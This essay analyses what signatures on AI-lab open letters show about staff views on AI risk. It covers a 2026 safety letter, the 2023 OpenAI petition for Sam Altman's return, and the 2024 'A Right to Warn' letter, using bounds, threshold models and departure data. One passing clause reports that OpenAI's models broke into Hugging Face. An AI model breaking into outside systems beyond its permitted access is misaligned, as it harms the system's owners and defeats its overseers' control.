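Here s is the share of staff who signed and q is the share of non-signers who agree with the text. The formula assumes that every signer agrees. The list gives s but no information about q, which could be anything from 0 (only the signers agree) to 1 (all staff agree).

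The share of staff who agree therefore lies between 9.8% and 100% at Anthropic, and between 3.3% and 100% at OpenAI. Anthropic's share minus OpenAI's could be as low as about −90 percentage points (9.8 − 100), if only the signers agree at Anthropic and everyone agrees at OpenAI, or as high as about +97 points (100 − 3.3) in the opposite case. Without the letter, the difference could have been anywhere from −100 to +100, so nearly 900 signatures narrow that 200-point range by only 13 points.

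Even these bounds are slightly too high, because some people sign texts they only half believe. If one in ten of Anthropic's signers did not agree with the letter, the lower bound would be 8.8%. Non-signers surely agree less often than signers do, but if all the signers agree, this barely narrows the bounds.

Narrower bounds require an assumption about how often people who agree go on to sign. If nobody who disagrees signs, then

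share who signed = share who agree × signing rate among those who agree.

If half the staff at each company agreed with the text, about 20% of those who agreed would have signed at Anthropic, 7% at OpenAI and 4% at Google DeepMind. None of these rates is absurd, so the level of agreement could still be the same at all three companies.

An observer who is prepared to limit the signing rate can learn more, as the next table shows.

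| Signing rate among those who agree | Agreement at Anthropic | Agreement at OpenAI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything up to 100% | 10–100% | 3–100% | −90 to +97 |
| 10–40% at each company | 25–98% | 8–33% | −9 to +90 |
| 15–30% at each company | 33–65% | 11–22% | +10 to +54 |
| 20% at both | 49% | 17% | +32 |

The share of employees who signed is 2.9 times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Agreement is therefore more common at Anthropic only if employees who agreed were less than 2.9 times as likely to sign there as at OpenAI. If they were more than 2.9 times as likely to sign, agreement is more common at OpenAI.

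Many readers of Trask's figures probably assume, without noticing, that employees who agreed with the statement were equally likely to sign it at each company. On that assumption, agreement can't exceed 34% at OpenAI or 20% at Google DeepMind, because it can't exceed 100% at Anthropic. Those ceilings look low for such a modest request. If an anonymous survey found that half of OpenAI's staff agreed with the statement, the assumption would be false.

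### Why the share is higher at Anthropic

Anthropic's higher share may mean that its staff are more worried, and the company's publications offer some support for this. Anthropic said that its own research on recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better AI systems), released the month before, pointed to the need for tools like those in the letter. Its employees may have been thinking about the subject more than people elsewhere. But OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face. If fresh alarm at one's own company were the main reason to sign, OpenAI's share should have been more than a third of Anthropic's.

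Another possibility is that the letter reached more people at Anthropic. If it reached half of Anthropic's staff but only a sixth of OpenAI's, about 20% of the people who saw it would have signed at each company. Reach could easily differ if the organisers had more friends at Anthropic, or if news spreads faster in a company half the size. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was the only company conspicuously absent from the list. An observer can't tell whether people there refused to sign or nobody asked them.

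The small number of signatures added after publication is rough evidence against the idea that OpenAI's staff hadn't heard about the letter. By then it was in the news, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it, so most interested employees must have known of it. If thousands of people at OpenAI had agreed with the letter but never received the link, many of them could now have signed. The list grew by only 190 names between 28 July and 2 August. Even if all 190 came from OpenAI, the share of its staff who had signed would have reached just 5%, about half of Anthropic's. However, reading about a letter is not the same as getting a message from a colleague who wants an answer, and adding a name probably seems less useful once the headlines have appeared. A breakdown of the late signers would be a better test. OpenAI accounted for 29% of the names on 28 July and Google for 17%, and if poor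 reach had held them back, their shares of the later names should be higher.

Signing may also have been easier at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, so employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their boss. Sam Altman is not among the senior OpenAI signers Mowshowitz lists, although the company backed the statement. The Next Web noted that Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Some Meta employees may have fully agreed with the letter but not signed it because they didn't want to contradict him.

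Finally, the companies may have hired different kinds of people. Anthropic has long presented itself as the safety-minded developer, and people who worry about AI have reason to prefer it to its competitors. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly complained that safety had come second to products, is on the list as an Anthropic employee. If 100 of Anthropic's signers had worked at OpenAI instead and signed there, the shares would have been 8.2% at Anthropic and 4.3% at OpenAI, and the gap would have shrunk from 6.5 points to 3.9.

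A difference in beliefs that comes from hiring is still real, so hiring doesn't make Trask's comparison wrong, but it does change what an outsider should conclude from it. If Anthropic's staff became worried because of what they saw inside the company, their signatures are evidence about things the public can't see, but if they were already worried when they applied, the signatures mostly show where worried people choose to work. Telling these apart would require surveying the same employees before and after they join.

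These explanations could all be partly true, and no single difference has to be large. If agreement, reach and willingness to sign were each 43% higher at Anthropic than at OpenAI, they would multiply to the full factor of 2.9.

### What job titles show

Comparisons within a company would avoid some of these problems, since everyone has the same employer. Many signers give a job title, which could help with such comparisons, but titles are an unreliable guide to who works on safety. Roughly 40 of the 867 named signers, less than 5%, have a title that mentions safety, alignment or similar work. The Decoder found safety researchers well represented, and it may be right, because titles miss many of them. Leike and Sam Bowman, for example, are both known for their work on alignment, but their entries say only "Anthropic". A title can also mention safety when the signer isn't a safety researcher,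 as with the recruiter for safety research.

Signers also describe their jobs differently from one company to another. At Meta, 18 of the 50 or so named signers give titles in safety, security, evaluations or a related field. Only a few of Anthropic's several hundred do, and the rest mostly call themselves "Member of Technical Staff" or give no title. Safety teams may account for a larger share of the support at Meta than at Anthropic, since safety staff at Meta may have been the most willing to disagree with Zuckerberg. But the same pattern would appear if Meta's employees merely described their jobs more precisely.

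To compare the signing rate of safety staff with that of their colleagues, an observer also needs to know how many safety staff there are. At least 18 of OpenAI's named signers have a title in safety, alignment or preparedness. If 300 people at OpenAI did such work, 6% of them signed, nearly twice the rate for the whole company. If 600 did, the figure is 3%, about the same as the company-wide rate.

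Senior people seem to have signed unusually often. Trask's total for the three companies was 4% of staff, and Mowshowitz remarked that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. Five of Anthropic's co-founders were on the list on the first day, as were the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz suspected that the organisers had concentrated on senior people at each company, which would make sense because famous names attract journalists and reassure other employees. Senior staff may also have less to fear from signing. Their high rate of signing is therefore weak evidence that they worry more than junior staff do.

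Below chief scientists, a signer's rank is hard to tell. Nicholas Joseph, who runs pretraining at Anthropic, is a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that a recent recruit might also use. Google's titles are more informative, and about 20 of its signers are graded "Staff" or higher, such as Staff Research Scientist or Principal Engineer. But outsiders don't know how many people at Google hold those grades, so they can't tell whether senior staff were more likely to sign. Google could work this out, because it has the staff directory and most of the signers' names are public.

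## Colleagues, money and the 2023 OpenAI petition

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed the 2023 petition, so there is little doubt about how many saw it. It is harder to tell why they signed, because they had several strong motives for doing so, and none of these required a view on how dangerous AI is.

### From Friday to Monday

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he then quit. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, filled in for Altman. Talks over the weekend about bringing him back failed, and late on Sunday the board named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive. Hours later Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a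 new AI research group.

By Monday morning staff were signing a petition. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported around 500 names at first and more than 700 by the afternoon. The Irish Times reported 747 by the end of the day. Later totals are slightly lower, at 739 in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* and 737 elsewhere. All these totals amount to 96% or 97% of staff, but the number who never signed could be between 23 and 33, which matters to anyone studying who didn't sign.

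The signers demanded that all the directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors ("such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd"), and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise they would leave "imminently" for Microsoft, which had assured them it had positions for everyone. In another sentence they wrote only that they "may choose to resign", so someone who didn't intend to leave could sign without strictly lying.

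In the passages that newspapers printed, the petition comes closest to a view on AI risk when it mentions OpenAI's "mission". OpenAI was founded to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and the staff and the board both claimed to be defending that aim. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified that executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By his account, Helen Toner, another director, replied to the effect that it would be consistent. An employee who cared a great deal about safety could have found her answer either principled or reckless.

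The board was at first prepared to test whether staff would really quit, according to The Irish Times. Five days after dismissing Altman, it voted to reinstate him.

### Anger, regard, money and pressure

The board's conduct was probably reason enough for some people to sign. It had removed a successful chief executive without explaining what he had been less than candid about. Engadget quoted a leaked memo in which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in communication" and said it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Employees who believed him had no reason to think the board was protecting anyone from dangerous AI. Employees may also have heard mostly one side. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported testimony by Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, that the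 board had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Her account is second-hand, but it would help explain how quickly opinion hardened.

Many staff surely admired Altman and wanted him back for his own sake, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 747 signatures suggest. The slogan that Murati and others posted that Monday, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", does not mention him. Business Insider interviewed current and former employees soon afterwards. *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail's summary of the report, describes one who thought that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake.

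Shontell (2023) reported in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that employees were selling shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to end in early December, and the buyers had not yet wired the money. She thought the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. Sohail put a typical equity package at $2 million over four years, on top of base salaries that started at about $300,000.

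Sums like these can lead people to sign without changing what they believe. To take invented numbers, suppose an employee hopes to sell $1 million of shares and thinks one more signature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rescuing the sale. Signing takes a minute and is worth $1,000 on average, so even someone with no opinion about Altman or AI risk would sign.

Shontell also wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture-capital firms had helped to draft the petition. She named neither the firm nor her source, so the claim is weak evidence for an outsider. If it is true, investors in the company helped write the text that 97% of its staff endorsed.

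Threatening to resign is normally risky, but Microsoft's offer removed much of the risk. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, also publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay. Yet few people seem to have wanted to go. According to Sohail's summary, Business Insider's interviewees called the threat a bluff. Microsoft's promise to match their compensation was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would cover the equity they would lose. Another said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft because it was the slowest of the big companies.

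The board gave way to the threat to leave, which may have been a bluff. Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat, according to California Insider. Because nobody had to carry it out, the signers' later conduct can't show how many of them meant it.

Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Sohail's summary does not give their number or describe the pressure. The Irish Times, citing people familiar with the situation, reported that staff had pressed Sutskever increasingly hard over the weekend to change sides.

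Anger, admiration, money and pressure would lead an employee who was worried about risk to sign about as easily as one who wasn't. If these were the only motives, a signature would not be evidence of what the signer believed about risk. Testimony from two signers who did care about safety complicates this.

### Sutskever and Campbell under oath

In the spring of 2026, a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk argued that the company had abandoned its non-profit mission in order to enrich insiders. The lawyers went over the events of November 2023 in detail, and two witnesses explained why they had signed the petition.

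Sutskever had more reason than almost anyone to want Altman gone. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and had considered removing him for at least that long. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that in his memo Sutskever also accused Altman of making OpenAI a place "not conducive" to building safe artificial general intelligence. Partly because of this memo, the directors, including Sutskever, voted 4–0 on Friday to fire Altman, and by Monday Sutskever had signed the petition.

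Asked in court why he had reversed himself, Sutskever said he had worried that the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* quotes him as saying, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed". The Associated Press report *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) gives the same reason and explicitly links it to the letter. He did not say that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

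Sutskever was explaining his own about-turn two and a half years later, when he had a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, so he might remember his motives as better than they were. Questioned before the trial, he said he had not been concerned about losing his equity that weekend, which nobody can check. But what he said at the time fits his testimony fairly well. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported on the day the petition appeared that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal, and he promised then to do everything he could to reunite the company.

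The role of pressure is less clear. Calcalist reported his testimony that he deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and did not know about the staff revolt at first. This casts some doubt on the claim that staff were pressing him to change sides, though colleagues could have reached him in person.

Sutskever confirmed in court that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati, and he said before the trial that most or all of the screenshots in his memo, the main dossier against Altman, had come from her. Yet both of them signed the petition asking the board to bring Altman back.

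Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI on preparing the world for superhuman AI. Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider report, says she told the jury that she signed the petition only because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to safety. She had understood that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". The Mendocino Voice covered her testimony at length without mentioning the petition, so this explanation rests on a single report. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness against the company, so she might well have wanted to explain away a signature in Altman's favour. Still, her reasoning makes sense given what she knew then, because the board's plan had gone wrong and Microsoft had just offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

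### Altman's return as second best

Campbell's argument can be put as a choice between three outcomes. Suppose an employee gives a score of 10 to an OpenAI that carries on without Altman, 4 to an OpenAI with Altman back, and 0 to the company falling apart and its staff moving to Microsoft. If the petition succeeds, Altman returns. If it fails, the company holds together without him with probability p. The employee should sign if

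4 > 10 × p,

that is, if the chance of OpenAI surviving without Altman is below 40%. (One signature will almost never decide the matter, but that shrinks both sides of the comparison equally.) This person thinks Altman's removal was much the best outcome and signs for his return anyway.

The chance of survival, p, also depends on colleagues, because each one who threatens to leave makes collapse more likely. If p equals the share of staff who have not signed, this employee will sign only once 60% of the company has. At OpenAI that would be 462 people, fewer than the 505 in the first widely reported count.

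The scores are invented, but the example shows how concern about AI could lead employees either to sign or to refuse. An employee who feared Microsoft's attitude to safety would sign for that reason, while one who thought Altman was the danger, and that the board could still win, would refuse. If worried employees refused as rarely as their colleagues did, both groups would sign at the same rate, even though every worried employee had decided on grounds of safety. Finding no link between worry and signing would therefore not show that worry had played no part.

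### Preference falsification

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting one's views in public because of expected rewards or punishments. He argued that people deciding what to say in public weigh the effect on the outcome, the reactions of others, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. One voice among hundreds hardly affects the outcome, so the choice often depends on how other people's reactions compare with the discomfort of pretending.

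Those reactions get harsher as a petition with visible names grows. When 505 OpenAI employees had signed, a person who hadn't was one of about 265 and could plausibly have been asleep. There were 68 non-signers when the count reached 702, and 23 when it reached 747. By then it looked likely that Sam Altman, whose return they hadn't asked for, would soon be their boss again. A manager could easily identify so few people, even if none ever tried to.

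Neither Sutskever nor Campbell clearly falsified a preference. The petition asked for Altman's return, and both said they wanted that, given what they thought would happen otherwise. They did conceal something, since a reader of the list would not have guessed that Sutskever considered Altman a habitual liar. But someone can have a low opinion of Altman and still sincerely want him back. Preference falsification in Kuran's sense would require signers who privately hoped the petition would fail. Some of the employees who told Business Insider that they had felt pressured may have hoped so, but people can feel pressured to do something they would have done anyway.

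Kuran was especially interested in what happens when pressure lifts, and he used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe lost their apparent support so suddenly in 1989. OpenAI has had a very mild version of this. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. According to Fortune (2025), most of them had held jobs in safety, alignment or policy. At least three had signed the petition: Campbell, Todor Markov and Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy. Krueger and Markov were among the first 505. Markov told Fortune that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

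All three later took a public stand against the company, which shows that people could sign without remaining loyal to it. This is weaker evidence that they hid their views in 2023, because OpenAI broke up its main safety teams in the meantime, and people who signed sincerely could have changed their minds.

### Cascades

People can also follow one another without pretending. In a *cascade*, each person signs partly because others already have. A colleague's signature may reassure someone that the complaint is justified, make the threat more likely to work, or make it awkward to refuse.

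The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard model in a 1978 article on collective behaviour. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must have joined before they will. His example was a riot, but a petition works the same way. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 signs first, then the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

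If one threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still signs, but the petition ends with that single name because nobody left needs only one predecessor. The two groups are almost identical, but as Granovetter remarked of his rioters, a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

A count near 100% is therefore compatible with very different groups. Here are three invented companies with 100 employees each.

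| Company | Sign regardless of others | Wait for others | Never sign | Final signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| B | 30 | 67, each until there are 30 names | 3 | 97 |
| C | 1 | 96, until there are 1, 2, 3 … 96 names | 3 | 97 |

At company A, nearly everyone wants the petition enough to start it. At B, only 30 people do, and the other 67 might agree mildly, not care or be privately opposed. If one of those 30 had waited with the others, the petition would have stopped at 29 signatures. At C, the outcome depends almost entirely on one person. The published list has 97 names in all three cases.

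OpenAI's petition could have come from any of these patterns. Its speed doesn't show which, since we would expect 200 names in a few hours both from enthusiasts who had just heard about the petition and from people who had been watching the count. Sutskever testified before the trial that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He had worked with them for years, so he may have badly misread their feelings, perhaps because he hadn't asked many people, or the petition may have produced much more visible support than there had been on Friday.

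A secret ballot would have helped to show whether employees signed out of admiration for Sam Altman or because their colleagues were signing, but there is no sign that anyone held one. The leaked copies of the petition at least show roughly who signed early, who signed late and who did not sign.

### Late and missing names

In September 2024, after Murati and two research leaders announced they were leaving, a pseudonymous forum user compared the order of the signatures with departures from OpenAI. The petition had leaked three times, with 505, 667 and 702 names, so the user could sort employees by the first copy that listed them. The user then verified 56 departures of full-time staff in the ten months since the petition.

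| First appearance | Employees | Known departures | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with 505 names | 505 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Next 197 names | 197 | 13 | 6.6% |
| Not in the copy with 702 names | 68 | 19 | 27.9% |

The 68 people missing from the copy with 702 names left at about five times the rate of everyone else. If leaving had nothing to do with signing, about 5 of the 56 departures would have come from this group. The actual number was 19, which is far too many to be due to chance. There's no good evidence, however, that the first 505 signers differed from the next 197. If the 37 departures among signers had been spread at random, about 27 would have come from the first 505, and 24 did.

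The user found that 11 of the 19 missing employees who later left had belonged to the Superalignment team or worked closely with it. The team, which Sutskever and Jan Leike led, did research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The 11 included Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo. Another eight people with such ties to the team had signed and then left. Four of the eight, including Sutskever and Markov, were among the first 505 to sign, and two signed only between the second leak and the third.

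Gizmodo had made a similar check in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. It compared recent departures with a copy of the petition obtained by The New York Times, which also had 702 names. Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and the researcher Andrej Karpathy were missing. Gizmodo added that they might have signed later, but would then have been among the last to do so. The forum user's tally includes the same six people, so the article confirms who was missing from the list but is not independent evidence of a pattern.

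Another forum user objected that the shared document for signatures had crashed. Adding names became slow, and some people may have appeared on the list long after they asked to sign. The order of the first 702 names is therefore nearly useless, though the tally showed little pattern in it anyway. People missing from the last leaked copy also did not necessarily refuse to sign. If the final total was 747, then 45 of the 68 missing people signed later that day. All 19 leavers could be among those 45, or all 19 could be among the 23 who never signed, so the departure rate among those 23 could be anything from 0% to 83%.

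But a crash can't easily explain why the missing people were so much more likely to leave. It would have delayed loyal and disaffected staff alike, so it would have weakened any link between late signing and leaving. The person who raised the objection accepted that not signing was strongly related to not wanting to sign, because so small a team would otherwise be unlikely to have so many late or missing members.

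The count also has smaller problems. Some people were probably travelling or offline that weekend. Two of the non-signers who left may have been contractors, who couldn't sign, but excluding them lowers the non-signers' departure rate only from 28% to 26%. Departures of safety researchers also attract more attention than those of accountants, so the count probably missed more departures among signers. For this to explain the whole gap, however, about 196 signers would have had to leave, instead of the 37 counted.

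The finding about the Superalignment team is less reliable than the overall difference. The user defined the category after seeing who had left, and included policy staff who "seem to have been closely connected" with the team. When a category is defined this way, it is easy to include a few too many people who fit the story. The lists also cover only people who left, so they omit any team member who signed on Monday morning and still worked at OpenAI. The figure of 11 missing out of 19 therefore isn't the share of the whole team that held back. The user did mention reports that many of the team never signed.

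A research paper's author list is a fairer group to check, because nobody can change it afterwards. Someone noticed during the crisis that a paper on automated interpretability (using AI to explain how other AI models work) had nine authors still at OpenAI, and that only five of them had signed when about 700 of the 770 staff had. If each author had the company's average chance of signing, four or more would be missing from about one in 200 such papers. But OpenAI had published many papers, and a reader looking for safety researchers would naturally open this one. Several of its authors were also on the Superalignment team, so this evidence partly overlaps with the evidence about that team.

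Excluding the 11 leavers from the team's circle, 8 of the other 57 employees missing from the petition left (14%). Excluding the 8 leavers from that circle who signed, 29 of the other 694 signers left (about 4%). The gap is smaller but remains, and the 8 leavers missing from the petition include a recruiter, a marketer and someone in finance or accounting. Concern about AI was therefore not the only thing connecting a missing signature with leaving. Some may already have been unhappy at OpenAI, or about to leave, and had little reason to spend a weekend trying to rescue it.

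The departures also tell us little about why people hadn't signed ten months earlier. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team shortly after Sutskever left, which gave its members a reason to leave in 2024 whatever they had thought of the petition. Non-disparagement agreements also discouraged some former staff from explaining themselves. A missing name can be misleading too. Leike was not in the copy with 702 names, but he had posted separately that the board should resign, one of the petition's main demands.

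Staff who worked on the most serious risks from AI were probably less likely than their colleagues to sign promptly, though the estimated difference depends on the size of the group. If the team and its close collaborators numbered 30, at least 37% of them were missing from the last leaked copy, compared with about 8% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 4.8. If they numbered 60, the ratio is 2.3. These figures would be higher if the count overlooked missing members who stayed at OpenAI, and lower if it included missing people who didn't belong in the group.

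Suppose that 30% of staff were worried, and that worried people across the company behaved like this group. An employee whose name was missing from the last leaked copy would then have a 50% to 67% chance of being worried, compared with 23% to 28% for an employee whose name was on it.

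## Fear of the employer and anonymous signatures

Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both missing from the last leaked copy of the 2023 petition, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* the following June. That letter has 13 signatures, whereas the petition had more than 700. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that hardly anyone at OpenAI shared the signers' concerns, because signing the petition was fairly safe and possibly profitable, while people who signed the letter could lose a job or a fortune.

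### Thirteen signatures

The letter's page gives each signer's company and whether they still worked there, even for those who withheld their names.

| Employer | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current staff | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former staff | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current staff | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former staff | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. If anonymity had nothing to do with still working there, this would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, given that six of the 11 OpenAI signers were anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. (He had once worked at Anthropic, which is probably why Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, included that company among the signers' employers.)

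The signers asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies would not ban criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with *vested equity*, the shares an employee has already earned. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it first.

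### What signing could cost

The month before, the news site Vox had revealed the terms of the exit agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed, the reporter Kelsey Piper wrote in a passage reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Futurism also quoted her finding that anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

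Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Responding to the Vox report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He also said that the clause should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. But a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out, and those who kept quiet couldn't have known that OpenAI wouldn't.

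Current staff had other things to lose, including their salaries, future shares and good relations with their managers. Confidentiality agreements also limited what they could reveal. Verma and Tiku cited an earlier Washington Post report that senior leaders at OpenAI had feared retaliation from Altman before the board dismissed him in 2023.

An outsider can rarely tell whether such fears are justified. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Her former colleagues could become more careful without knowing who is right.

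OpenAI changed several of its rules in 2024. Senator Warren's office (2024) listed the changes that the company had described to senators:

- In March it opened an "Integrity Line" for anonymous reports.
- It cancelled the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff, told employees so in May, and sent a further notice in July.
- Its handbook now prohibits retaliation and says that employees may report to any government agency.

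Some whistleblowers still complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that July. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law, for example by requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

The May notice had officially withdrawn the threat to equity before *A Right to Warn* appeared on 4 June, but the four current employees still withheld their names. They may not have trusted a promise only a few weeks old, or they may have been more afraid of losing their jobs than their shares.

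### Who signs when the cost is high

To see how a high cost affects who signs under the signing rule, suppose 1,000 employees all agree with a letter and each own $2 million of shares. To sign it, 900 of them would give up at most $1,000, 90 would give up at most $100,000, and 10 would give up at most $2 million.

Suppose 1,000 employees agree with an open letter, and each holds $2 million in shares. If signing by name brings a 50% chance of losing the shares, the expected loss is $1 million, and 10 people sign. If anonymity cuts that chance to 1%, the expected loss is $20,000, and 100 people sign. If there is no risk, all 1,000 sign. The number of signatures rises a hundredfold although nobody has changed their mind about the letter.

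The 10 who sign even when they have the most to lose are intensely committed. But one of the 900 would also sign by name if they had already sold their shares, or had left and no longer depended on the company. A letter that is risky to sign therefore attracts people who are very worried, already gone or financially free, and the list of names doesn't show which of these applies to each signer. Kokotajlo was clearly very worried, since he told the Post that he had "lost hope" that OpenAI would act responsibly.

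The total number of signers is almost useless for estimating how many employees agreed. OpenAI had about 770 staff at the time of the petition and probably more by June 2024, so its four current signers were at most about 0.5% of the workforce. If one in 20 of those who agreed dared to sign, 80 people agreed, but if only one in 100 did, the number rises to 400, more than half of the 770.

Each signature is strong evidence that the signer is worried, because hardly any unworried employee would risk angering their employer by signing. As with any letter that few people sign, the absence of a name is almost no evidence of what that employee believes.

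### The complaint that the letter said too little

Some readers thought the signers had wasted their chance. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. He found one specific complaint in The New York Times' article about the group, which was Kokotajlo's statement that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied the claim.

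In *The Open Letter*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond wrote that he had expected warnings about bias, misinformation and loss of control, and was baffled to read so much about non-disclosure agreements. He thought the signers should speak out, because smart people can always find other work or write books.

The letter's signers said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. This is weak evidence, because someone with nothing to reveal could say the same. Their claim became more believable when Microsoft, according to Senator Warren's office, reversed its denial and admitted that a model had been tested in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

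In September 2024, one of the signers, William Saunders, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he said that for long periods weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He said that OpenAI's new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that OpenAI had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing. He also said that the leaders of the Superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. This is one man's account, but it shows that at least one signer had concerns far more specific than anything in the letter. His requests to the senators included legal protection for employees who speak up.

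Hammond's complaint matters for inferring what signers believe about risk. The letter mentions dangers up to human extinction, but all four of its requests are about the freedom to speak. An employee who thought extinction far-fetched could sincerely support them on principle. But few people would risk millions of dollars for that principle alone, so the financial risk probably did more than the wording to deter unworried people from signing.

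### Former staff speak more readily

Seven former and four current OpenAI employees signed *A Right to Warn*. The company had about 770 staff half a year earlier. At that size, the two groups would have signed at the same rate only if there were about 1,350 former employees. That is implausible for a company so small, so former staff were almost certainly more willing to sign.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Less than two weeks later, nine former employees signed a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt a restructuring that would end the non-profit's control of OpenAI. The letter had more than 30 signers. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) names five people who took part in both, so the 21 signatures from former employees came from 16 people. Two of the five, Jacob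 Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, had also signed *A Right to Warn*. Adding up the signatures on such documents therefore overestimates the number of dissidents.

Former staff are more openly critical partly because they risk less by speaking out. But people who are alarmed by a company are also more likely to leave it, as Kokotajlo did, so former staff would probably be more critical even if everyone could speak freely. Their views therefore don't show what current staff believe.

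Former employees may also have interests of their own. OpenAI's spokesperson answered the 2025 letter by saying that some of "these former employees" now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The organisers replied that none of the letter's signers did. But Todor Markov, who joined the court brief and not the letter, appears on the 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* list as an Anthropic employee. His OpenAI shares, however, make it hard to attribute his criticism to self-interest.

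Two recent statements by Anthropic researchers fit this pattern only partly. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly and said he was leaving the industry. Evan Hubinger publicly called him "correct" and added, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Both men had signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names. Coxon spoke out as he left, but Hubinger had not said he was leaving, so some employees evidently feel able to say very alarming things in public.

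### How verified anonymity works

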